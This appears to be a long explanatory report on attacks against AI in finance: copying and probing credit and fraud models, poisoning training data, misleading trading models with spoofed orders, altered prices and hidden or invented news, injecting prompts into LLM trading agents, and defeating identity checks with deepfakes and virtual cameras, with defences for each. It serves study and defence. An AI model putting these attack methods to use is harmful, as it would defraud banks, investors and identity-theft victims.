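He sees only "approved" or "declined", so he has to search for the amount at which the answer changes. Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow a €1,024 range to €1. The limit is €500 for an ordinary daytime payment, about €312 for a new payee, €350 at night, and €387 after one earlier payment that day. These four limits, found with ten queries each, determine the weights relative to one another, so 40 queries are enough to predict every decision.

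Larger models take more queries to copy. The boosted-tree model in the Milan tests had 32 trees with at most three yes-or-no questions each, so it had no more than 96 cut-off values. At ten queries per cut-off, copying it would take roughly 1,000 queries. A hypothetical model with 500 trees of 63 questions each would take about 315,000. These figures are rough because an exact copy may need more queries and a useful approximation far fewer.

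Coarse answers make a model harder to copy because each one gives the attacker less information. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a score with three decimals carries almost ten. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter had its scores to work from, because the product wrote them into email headers. Query limits also slow copying. At 20 queries a day, one customer would need 43 years to make 315,000 queries, but a thousand fake customers would need 16 days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the bank checks new accounts.

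Payment models have some protection against copying because an approved test payment changes the customer's history, which disturbs what the attacker is measuring. Lenders are more exposed if they offer online eligibility checks that leave no mark on a credit file, because an attacker can easily repeat these with invented details. Honest applicants need to know why they were refused, but an attacker can use the same reasons to learn which fields matter.

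### Was this person in the training data?

*Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Many models fit the records they learned from better than new ones, so the attacker enters the person's details and takes an unusually confident score as a sign of membership. If a lender trained its model only on its own borrowers, correctly identifying a member reveals that the person had a loan there.

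A test for whether someone's record was in the training data can beat chance and still be nearly useless. Suppose 1% of the people an attacker checks are in the data, and his test flags 60% of them but also 40% of everyone else. Only about 1.5% of the people he flags are members. A test that flags just 5% of members but only one non-member in 10,000 is far more dangerous, because about 83% of the people it flags are members. With either test, the attacker must already have most of the person's record, and an answer of only "approved" or "refused" doesn't show him the model's confidence, which he is looking for.

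### Who could do it?

An outside criminal has little reason to set out to poison a bank's fraud model, because a fraud that evades the model pays immediately. He may still poison it unintentionally if he controls accounts for weeks and the bank trains the model on unreported fraud. Staff at least have a chance to check the data at banks that do not let models keep learning by themselves, such as those in the ECB's workshops. Outsiders can more easily influence systems that learn from user ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that they can provoke a language model into giving bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up. A criminal would use up many cards copying a card-fraud model by querying it, so a lender's eligibility check is a more realistic target for copying.

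An insider with access to the training data is much more dangerous than an outsider. Flipping 5% of a million labels means 50,000 edits, which any decent log would show, but a backdoor may need far fewer. An insider who can take the model file may not need to query the model. The same access may offer quicker ways to steal money, such as changing a threshold or approving an accomplice's payment by hand.

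Poisoned data or models from one supplier could affect many banks at once. The supplier would be risking its own business, so the likelier culprit is a corrupt employee or an intruder there. *AI Integrity* recommends digital signatures on model files to stop someone from swapping in a poisoned version. A signature proves that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the model was clean when it was signed.

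A member of a federated group is the attacker best placed to corrupt or copy the model, because it can send updates that nobody can trace back to real payments and already holds a copy of the shared model. But a bank that poisoned the model would weaken its own fraud detection and risk its licence. Those risks don't deter a dishonest employee or an intruder at a member bank, so the other members are exposed by whichever bank has the weakest security.

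## How can false orders, prices and news mislead trading systems?

Trading programs use public data such as orders and news, so an attacker may be able to mislead them without access to the firms that run them or to their training data.

### False orders

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each stock, a list of orders to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, each with a price and a number of shares. A trade happens when the highest price a buyer offers meets the lowest price a seller will accept. Orders further from the current price wait in the book, and their owners can cancel them.

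Traders use the order book to judge supply and demand, which gives some of them a reason to falsify it. In *spoofing*, a trader places orders that he means to cancel. For example, someone who wants to sell places large buy orders slightly below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid higher, he sells to them, and then he cancels his buy orders. The United States banned the practice in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

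Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether a program could compute misleading orders. Their target models forecast whether a share's price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The only input was the last minute of the book's average price, weighted by the number of shares at each price. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.02, so the average is $9.01. An attacker who adds a buy order for 500 shares at $8.96 lowers the average to $9.00, although no share has changed hands. (A person would see the new order as extra demand, but it pulls this particular average down.)

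In the first experiment, the attacker knew the model and had the whole minute of market data in advance. On Ford shares, the attacker's orders, worth $24,055 on average and about 0.4% of the shares in the order book, cut a neural network's accuracy from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth over $2 million cut it by only 3 percentage points. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so the network was a weak forecaster even before the attack. However, Goldblum and colleagues note that even profitable models beat simple baselines by only a few points.

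A real attacker cannot know the next minute of trading, so the second experiment used one fixed sequence of orders, prepared in advance on a surrogate model. On Ford, a sequence of about 0.8% of the order book's size turned 40% of the correct forecasts of a different type of neural network into the forecast the attacker wanted. Against a simple linear model, the figure was 12%. In effect, the program found a form of spoofing by itself, since some sequences alternated buy and sell orders to create a brief dip in the average, after which the model forecast a recovery.

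Forecasts for Nvidia hardly changed. Its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford's, and traded about a fifth as much as Ford's did. An attacker who could add only whole shares could therefore change the average only in large steps.

An attacker normally recovers the $24,055 needed to back his orders. Goldblum and colleagues put the average loss per attack below $1, because few orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. That average excludes fees, and a single attack could lose far more if other traders fill the orders and the price then moves against him. The simulation replayed recorded trading, so other traders could not react to the false orders. It measured wrong forecasts but not the attacker's profit, which would have to be worth the risk of prosecution.

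### False prices

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack that alters the price feed rather than the order book, because an order book can change completely before an attacker's orders take effect. The three neural networks under attack used 25 minutes of prices to forecast whether a share would be higher or lower five minutes later. The researchers used data from three trading days in January 2018 to compute a small fixed pattern of price changes that pushed forecasts towards "rise", then added it to prices from the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents on a $141 share.

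With the false prices, the networks forecast a rise more than 92% of the time. This overstates the effect, because about half the forecasts would have been "rise" anyway. In a wider test on 15 shares, the false prices altered 40% to 44% of forecasts, while random price changes of the same size altered 16% to 18%. A pattern prepared on one network worked about as well on the other two, though all three computed their features in the same way. The attack was least effective in a week when the whole market fell sharply.

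This attack needs no trading capital, but the attacker must intercept the feed, break into the broker that supplies it, or be the broker. A trader can detect tampering by comparing one broker's prices with another's, but this costs money, and untampered feeds also differ slightly because of errors and timing. Retraining the networks on altered prices was a poor defense. When altered prices made up 40% of the retraining data, the networks still forecast a rise about 70% of the time under attack, and their accuracy on unaltered prices fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%.

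Research has since moved mostly from prices to text. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) cites a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 that found only six on attacks against automated trading, including the two above. A 2025 study from the same group attacked a program that traded on prices alone, under tighter limits on the attacker's time. The researchers then searched another 25,000 papers up to September 2025 and found no others.

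### Headlines with hidden changes

Rizvani and colleagues built a trading program that uses both prices and news. A neural network forecasts the next day's price from the last 50 days of trading. A language model matches each headline to a company and scores its tone from −1 to 1, and the program averages the scores over seven days. A weighted sum of the price forecast and the average tone determines whether the program buys, stays out or bets on a fall. It decides at most once a day for each stock and trades at the next morning's opening price, with allowances for fees and worse prices than expected. In a simulation of trading from February 2024 to April 2025, it started with $1 million, traded ten large American stocks and gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version without the news.

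Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in two ways that a human reader would not notice. One replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so the model may fail to match the headline to the company. The other adds a phrase about losses and layoffs that a web page hides from readers but keeps in its code. Each simulated attack changed the headlines about one share on one day. The researchers ran one for every share on every day, about 8,000 in all.

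FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, failed to match 99% of the headlines with altered letters, and the hidden phrase reversed the tone of 66%. The program's return over the 14 months fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the altered letters and 3.2 with the hidden phrase.

The abstract reports that the attacks cut annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, but that figure covers the whole 14 months and comes from the worst of the thousands of trials, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia's name the next day raised the final return by 4.6 points. Changing one trade affects how much cash the program has for every later trade, so luck accounts for part of these swings. The average loss of three to four points is a better guide, although it comes from one portfolio over one period.

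Some other language models did better than FinBERT, and some did worse. With altered letters, the average change in return was 0.5 percentage points for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.9 for FinLLaMA, another finance-trained model. But without an attack, the program gained 16.8% with o3 and 19.5% with FinLLaMA. By these figures, o3 would be a better choice than FinLLaMA only if the owner thought the chance of an attack during the 14 months was about 80% or more.

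The attack depends on someone, such as a rogue editor or an intruder who intercepts the feed, altering a headline before it reaches the program. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for trading or analysis. The researchers consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. Firms that collect web pages directly are more exposed. Three of four common collection tools left hidden text in place, and none corrected look-alike letters. In the experiment, a small cleaning program undid all the letter changes in less than a tenth of a second per headline, but an attacker could choose other look-alikes.

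### Invented news

Cleaning up text doesn't stop lies written in ordinary letters. Wang and Saxena tested such lies on a trading agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent received recent prices, technical indicators and news about a share, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold and how many shares to trade. The attacker could publish posts but knew nothing about the agent.

The whole study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. In the main test, invented information changed 62% of decisions, while planted instructions (prompt injection) changed 14%, or 16% excluding instructions that tried to misuse tools the agent did not have. Acting on news is part of the agent's task, whereas planted instructions conflict with the ones it already has.

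Concrete false claims worked best, changing 79% of decisions, while vague claims about the market's mood changed 51%. Among invented events, a rumour of export controls succeeded 87% of the time, while a report of an investigation by the US markets regulator succeeded only 29% of the time. Success varied more by stock than by technique, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

Small changes in wording could also determine whether a report changed the agent's decision. A report of a chief executive's arrest changed it every time when the report cited an official source and sounded urgent. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the urgency from the same claim, the decision never changed. Hedging words such as "unconfirmed" cut success by 60% to 80%. They ran each version only five times on one stock, so the drop to zero may not hold more widely. An earlier study of AI forecasters,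 which Wang and Saxena cite, found that the claimed publisher made no difference.

The attacks' success also depended on what the agent was already going to do. A fake panel of favourable indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold but only 12% when it had been about to buy, since good news rarely changes a decision to buy. False facts changed 69% of the hold decisions and 100% of the buy decisions. In a separate test, no attack changed the decision once the agent owned the stock. This does not show that the agent was safe, because it was going to sell anyway, and a false report that led it to sell counted as a failed attack. A more cautious trading setting cut the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%.

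The agent detected when a report named the wrong company, and such reports changed only 7% of decisions. In a test on three stocks, adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not weaken the false report's effect. However, none of those headlines contradicted the report, whereas real news coverage would soon contradict a false report of an arrest.

False news that changed an agent's trades did not always cost the victim money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks by an agent with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money. Each piece of invented good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares. A sustained campaign of good news left the account $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while a campaign of bad news left it $309 worse off. The attacker controlled the agent's trades but could not control how the market moved. Posting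 false news costs almost nothing, but an attacker would also need money to trade with in order to profit from it.

These figures come from simulated trading by a small test agent, about 130 lines of code around one call to an older, cheap model. Wang and Saxena argue that private investors would choose such a model because it is fast and inexpensive. An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares at all, even in a direction the attacker did not want. Chance does not explain the changes, since 150 repeat runs without false news produced none. But the main test did not compare false news with harmless or true new reports, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from adding any new text.

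### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena also ran five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models. The table shows what share of decisions on five stocks changed.

| Model | All five attacks | False facts | Fake indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

GPT-4o may have rejected every fake indicator because a larger model can compare them with the real ones it has been given, but it has no similar data for checking a report of an arrest. GPT-5 ignored false facts about the two stocks in which it had no position but often acted on them when it already owned shares. Its 60% result for fake indicators comes from a single text tried on five stocks, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o at spotting them.

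The way a test presents the false report can make a model seem safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, never changed its decision when the report came at the end of the feed, labeled as adversarial. It changed 46% of its decisions when the same report appeared at the top as an ordinary headline. Three other models, from OpenAI and Google, changed 60% to 72% under the same conditions. These tests used only the 12 strongest event reports and three stocks.

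Dividing the work among several agents made the system more resistant in some arrangements. A single agent changed 75% of its decisions in this test. The most resistant design changed 9%. In that design, three analysts separately examined the company, the prices and the market's mood, an aggregator combined their reports, and a trader decided. A chain of a news analyst, a risk evaluator and a trader changed 28% of its decisions. When three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided, the rate was 74%, because the debate turned one false report into an apparent consensus.

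In all three designs, the false story still appeared in messages between the agents, and the attack failed only when the trader did not act on the story. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, which tested a different attack on each role, also found that effects spread through the team. Wang and Saxena checked whether the most resistant design was simply trading less. On ordinary news, it traded as often as the single agent, but both traded only one stock in eight. The test did not show whether the aggregator would play down a true report of an arrest as readily.

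### Why the success rates differ

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower success rate with a more elaborate attack. A program made small false changes to genuine Bitcoin news and used the agent's reactions to choose later changes. It could also alter the agent's instructions, for example to encourage overconfidence. Over 60 days of 2023 data, it changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). The altered stories had to stay close to the originals and get past a detector, so the program could not invent an event as dramatic as an arrest. The agent's return fell only from 23.5% to 22.3%, and the three rival attacks in the study all raised it. When the agent also received a summary of past price patterns, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16, which is weak evidence that the summary helped.

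A false story can mislead an agent only if the agent finds it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) measured this step separately in systems that search the news before they forecast share prices and other events. The attacker published one invented article and had no access to the system. When the researchers placed the article directly in front of the model, 82% of the stock forecasts that had disagreed with it switched to agree, as did 74% of those on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The models were newer than Wang and Saxena's and included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. A genuine article in the same place changed 22% of stock decisions, while the false one changed 64%, so most of the effect came from the false claim rather than from adding new text.

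Simple systems seldom found the article by themselves. Let *e* be the share of runs that find it, *r* the share of opposing forecasts that switch when they do, and *f* the share that switch when they don't. The overall rate is then

*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the best of the simple search methods, *e* was about 15%, *r* 76% and *f* 20%, which gives 28%. About 17 of those 28 percentage points come from forecasts that switched without the article, because of ordinary variation between runs.

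More thorough searching made the attack easier. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. Both systems run many searches with different wording, and they found the false article in about 90% of runs. The archives they searched held only a few thousand passages, so one article might be harder to find on the open web.

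| Study | What the attacker supplies | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | Hidden text in a real headline | FinBERT reverses the headline's tone | 66% |
| Wang and Saxena | Invented information, always in the agent's feed | Any change in action or number of shares | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Altered news that the agent has to find | Any changed decision | 27% |
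| Zhang and Stadie | Invented article placed in front of the model | An opposing stock forecast switches | 82% |
| Zhang and Stadie | Invented article that the two rebuilt systems have to find | An opposing stock forecast switches | 33% and 41% |

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a rate of 93.4% against financial language models such as FinBERT. This is higher than any rate in the table, but they measured it on standard financial text datasets, not on trades.

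Counting every changed decision as a success overstates the attacker's control, though not by much in Wang and Saxena's experiment. When an invented event changed a decision, the change went in the intended direction 87% of the time.

A firm that monitors only a forecaster's average accuracy can also miss an attack. In Zhang and Stadie's stock tests, average accuracy was 48% without the false articles and 52% with them, a difference within the range of chance. But the articles lowered accuracy from 50% to 15% when the attacker's chosen direction turned out to be wrong, and raised it from 46% to 86% when it was right. The forecasts had become about as accurate as the attacker's guesses.

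### Can a text filter recognise fake news?

If a false post announces a chief executive's arrest on Monday and a true post uses exactly the same words on Tuesday, a filter that examines only the text must pass both or block both. Wang and Saxena make this argument more generally. Filters against prompt injection look for commands, and invented news contains none. The details that make it effective, such as a named source and an urgent tone, are also common in real breaking news.

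Most fakes are not word-for-word copies of true reports, so a filter may still find clues in the text. Zhang and Stadie showed four models single passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if one article in a thousand were false, the models would flag about 460 of the thousand, and only one of those would be fake. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, so the text did contain some clues. But a trading system is not told how many of the articles it receives are false.

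When this check was used as a filter, only 23% of opposing forecasts switched, down from 74%. But it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles, which traders want most. An attacker could get around the filter by changing one fact in a real article. These altered articles were less persuasive than invented ones but much harder to remove. The filter caught only 35% of them, and they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

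### Checking sources and limiting trades

A firm can restrict its agent to acting on reports with a verifiable origin. Wang and Saxena suggest accepting claims signed or officially filed by the company, for example in EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company documents. This would keep the agent from acting on an invented post from an unknown account, but also on true early reports, since journalists often break news before the company confirms it.

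A claim from a verified source can still be false, as the post from the Associated Press's hijacked account showed. Official channels have carried false news as well. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon, filed on EDGAR in 2015, after which Avon's shares rose 20%. In 2021, a commercial news wire carried a fake press release about Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, which rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

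Cross-checking with a second outlet would catch many such lies, unless that outlet had copied the first or both had repeated the same press release. In Wang and Saxena's main test, false claims of agreement among several sources changed 62% of decisions. They recommend comparing separate news feeds but have not tested it, and waiting for a second source takes time.

Zhang and Stadie tested a related defence that divides the archive into eight parts and searches each in a separate run. The system reports the median forecast, so a single false article can influence only one run. With this defence, the share of opposing forecasts that switched fell from 82% to 14%. Four versions of the story, each written from a different angle, raised it to 38%. Adding the text filter brought that down to 11%, but 16 altered copies of a real article raised it to 18%, about twice the rate without an attack.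 The combined defence also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, compared with 9% when the undefended system was run again. Dividing the archive works only for a firm that controls its own, since nobody can divide the open web this way.

Limits on position size can reduce losses even when the system fails to recognise a false report. Wang and Saxena's agent put about $16,000 of its $20,000 into a trade after a false report. If the shares then fell 10%, it would lose $1,600. A rule limiting trades based on unconfirmed reports to 5% of the account's buying power would cap the trade at $1,000 and the loss at $100. The limit has to apply to the total from all unconfirmed reports, or an attacker could still trigger $16,000 of trades by posting 16 false reports. The rule also has to run outside the language model, so that a persuasive report cannot change it.

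Such a limit protects one account but not the market, because many agents may each make the same small trade. It also reduces the profit from true news. Wang and Saxena propose limits of this kind without measuring their cost. A firm can reduce that cost by raising the limit once an independent outlet or an official filing confirms the report.

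## Can synthetic faces, voices and documents defeat a bank's identity checks?

Several of the attacks described so far need accounts in other people's names, to receive stolen money or to send a lender thousands of test applications. Criminals have used altered faces and documents to open dozens of such accounts. Some checks are easier to get past than others. In independent tests, software that checks documents has done worse than software that checks faces.

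### Opening an account by phone

The applicant first photographs an identity document, and software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery. She then takes a selfie or a short video. One program compares her face with the photograph on the document, and another runs a *liveness check*, a test of whether a live person is present. Finally, the bank compares her name and date of birth with sanctions lists and other lists of people who need closer checks.

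| Step | What the software measures | Fraud it may let through | Honest applicants it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Whether the layout, print and security features look genuine | A forged or altered document | People with a worn card or a poor camera |
| Face match | How similar the selfie is to the document photo | A lookalike or a swapped face | People whose looks have changed |
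| Liveness check | Whether the video shows a live person | A photo, mask or synthetic video | People who move slowly or sit in bad light |
| List screening | How closely the applicant's details match a listed person's | A listed person with a differently spelled name | People who share a listed person's name |

A stricter threshold on any one check stops more fakes but also rejects more honest people, and these wrongful rejections add up across checks. If three checks each independently reject 5% of honest people, about 14% will fail at least one.

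List screening gives little protection against impersonation because it checks the name on the document. A criminal posing as someone with a clean record passes however strict the matching threshold is.

### Changing the face or changing the document

A *face swap* changes the selfie. Face-swap software finds the face in each frame of a video, keeps its position and expression, and draws the victim's features over it. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) treats the face match and the liveness check as separate tests, and explains how a real-time swap can pass both. The swapped face resembles the document photo, and it can turn or smile on request because the criminal makes those movements.

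A criminal can instead alter the photograph on a stolen document to show his own face, or a blend of his face and the victim's, and then take an ordinary selfie. The selfie matches the photograph and shows a live person, so he passes both face checks even though they work correctly, and only the document check can stop him.

A wholly synthetic identity combines a computer-generated face with an invented name, so there is no victim to complain. But the document has to be false too, and a bank that can query the issuing authority's records will find no such person. Identities that include a real person's details are harder to catch this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, describes "hybrid" identities in which criminals merged victims' details with their own to open bank accounts.

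Voice cloning works similarly. A program learns the pitch, timbre and rhythm of a person's speech from recordings and produces new sentences with the same qualities. Some banks recognise callers by comparing their voices with a stored numerical description of the customer's voice, and a good clone comes close to matching it.

### Showing a fake to the camera or bypassing the camera

In a *presentation attack*, the criminal holds a printed photograph, a screen or a mask in front of a real camera. In a *video injection attack*, he bypasses the camera and feeds synthetic video into the bank's software. On a laptop, he can do this with a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam.

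Video injection combines an attack on a device with an attack on a model. The device has to present the synthetic video as camera footage, and the video still has to fool the face match and the liveness check. The criminal uses his own device, which the bank's software wrongly trusts, so he doesn't have to break into the bank.

A liveness check that stops presentation attacks may miss injected video, because the video has no screen glare or paper edges to detect. The usual international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only presentation attacks. A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the European standard for identity proofing now requires independent tests against CEN/TS 18099.

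### What independent tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally and published the results without the vendors' names. Five of the seven document-checking systems accepted too many fraudulent documents and four rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones. Only one system met the targets for both kinds of error. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, so the test does not show how the systems handle foreign passports.

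Face matching went better, with 10 of 16 systems meeting every minimum requirement. But on the median system, impostors demographically similar to the victim succeeded 11 times as often as other impostors, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A criminal with many stolen documents can exploit this by choosing the victims who look most like him. One vendor, Shufti, reports that its own system made 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by demographically similar impostors.

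The DHS tested active liveness checks, which ask the user to do something such as turn her head, and passive ones, which only analyse the picture. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems accepted few enough attacks to meet the requirement, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a university test of injected video.

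| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DHS: document check with the fewest false rejections | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| DHS: best passive liveness check (Paravision) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| DHS: active liveness check (Idemia) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| DHS: active liveness check with no accepted attacks | 0% | About 6% |
| Firc and colleagues: injected face swaps | 2.8% | 11.1% |

The vendors identified themselves. A press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), says that Identy.io's system was the only one to stop every attack, so it must be the one that turned away about 6% of genuine users. Paravision argues that its result disproves the idea that passive checks are weaker than active ones. One good product does not show that, since the other 11 passive systems missed the security requirement. The DHS also tested the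 passive systems on stored samples and the active ones with real users, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a check with a low error rate. If a check accepts 3.3% of fakes and each attempt is independent, a gang that submits 30 fake applications has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The DHS liveness figures are for presentation attacks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a test against injected video. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which a public program swapped another face onto theirs in real time. The system, which combined existing deepfake detectors with random instructions such as turning the head or covering the mouth, missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly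 10%. The results also exclude sessions that timed out, and including them could change either rate.

The instructions helped overall. One detector's AUROC for telling attacks from genuine sessions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the movements. But against one of the two face-swap programs, covering part of the face lowered the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.840. This was probably because the researchers had switched on a setting that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, though they did not test the program without it. In earlier research, covering the face was effective against older face-swap programs, so a bank needs to retest its instructions as these programs improve.

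Attackers also took longer to complete each action, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the program, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. Part of the delay comes from generating the video and passing it through the virtual camera. The delay is useful but weak evidence by itself, because an honest customer with a slow connection might show a similar one.

None of these tests covered voice recognition.

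### When the software was deceived

A Dutch man opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The bank asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and he submitted doctored images of his own face. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies when asked. The scheme came to light when an application paired a woman's document with a selfie showing a man. In June 2026 he was sentenced to two and a half years in prison, according to van Dijke's *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (2026).

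Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of the applications succeeded. iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, says the group merged their own faces into the photographs on the cards. If so, a better liveness check alone might not have stopped them, because the person in front of the camera could have been real.

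An Indian government advisory of June 2026 warned that fraudsters use fake job interviews and video calls to record victims' faces and persuade them to perform particular facial actions, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026). A recording of someone blinking or looking at the screen could later be used to pass a liveness check that always makes the same request. Varying the requests would make such recordings less useful.

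There is little official data on how often synthetic faces, voices and documents defeat banks' identity checks. Banks reported more suspected deepfakes to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in 2023 and 2024, often in identity documents, but FinCEN's alert gave no total for losses. Banks often found the fakes only when they reviewed account-opening files again, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on identifying deepfakes targeting financial institutions* (2024).

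### When a person was deceived

The largest losses involved no automated identity check. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, and the bank lost €95 million, of which it later recovered about €53 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). A FATF case study describes the same kind of fraud at a multinational firm, which lost $25 million after a video conference with synthetic executives.

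The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported in total, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment scams, so most of the money came from people who were persuaded to invest. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. Even an accurate total would be very weak evidence of how often deepfakes get past a bank's software.

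### Which defences help?

In *device attestation*, a security chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and that nobody has altered the bank's app. A bank that requires it blocks virtual cameras on laptops. A criminal can still point an attested phone at a screen playing the fake video, but that is a presentation attack rather than video injection, and ordinary liveness checks are designed to catch it. Attestation does not detect altered documents, and it fails if the attacker can compromise the phone without the chip detecting it. A bank that also accepts applications through a web browser is still exposed to virtual cameras there.

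Other signals can help show where a video came from. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* investigates whether the small movements of a phone during a selfie can help expose fakes, though its simulated attacks fall short of a full injection test. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) uses the faint noise pattern each camera sensor leaves in its pictures. In a small experiment with three cameras, deepfake videos passed a simple liveness check based on blinking and eye movements but failed the noise test. A bank needs earlier pictures from the same camera for comparison, so the method suits existing customers better than new ones.

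A cryptographically signed digital identity addresses the weakest step, the document check. The issuing authority signs the holder's details, and any change to the name or photograph invalidates the signature. In answers issued in September 2026, US regulators confirmed that banks may accept mobile driving licences and similar credentials when they identify customers. According to Hughes, in *Federal Regulators Clear mDLs for Bank Onboarding*, the regulators' definition also requires the credential to be tied to a device and protected by an activation factor, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. The answers create no new legal duties, according to FinCEN (2026).

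The signature proves that the licence is genuine, but not that the person presenting it is its holder. Digital licences vary widely in how they check this, according to an official at NIST, the US standards agency, cited in Biometric Update's *NIST announces new mDL use case resources to support financial sector adoption*. A thief with the victim's phone and PIN might therefore present a valid licence. The signature is also valid if the issuer gave the licence to the wrong person.

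Confirming the request through a second channel would probably have stopped the Fideuram fraud if the bank had chosen the channel. The chairman got a second confirmation, but the fraudsters supplied it. If he had called Intesa's chief executive on a number he already knew, the cloned voice would have been useless. The same applies to new accounts. A code sent to a phone number that the applicant has just entered proves only that she has that phone. A letter sent to the officially registered address of the person she claims to be is much harder for an impostor to intercept.

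Delaying full account privileges limits the damage when every earlier check has failed. With a €500 cap on each new account's total outgoing payments in the first month, the Dutch fraudster's 46 accounts could have moved at most €23,000 in that time. The delay also gives staff time to review the file again and look for warning signs that FATF lists, such as several customers using one device or withdrawing money as soon as it arrives. But a criminal can wait until the cap ends, and the bank then depends on its payment monitoring. The delay also affects legitimate customers who need the account for wages and rent.

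### Whom stricter checks shut out

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are impostors. A liveness check with Idemia's error rates would stop 97 impostors and 475 honest people, so about five in six rejected applicants would be honest. A second attempt or a staff review can let in many of the honest ones, but it also gives the impostors another chance.

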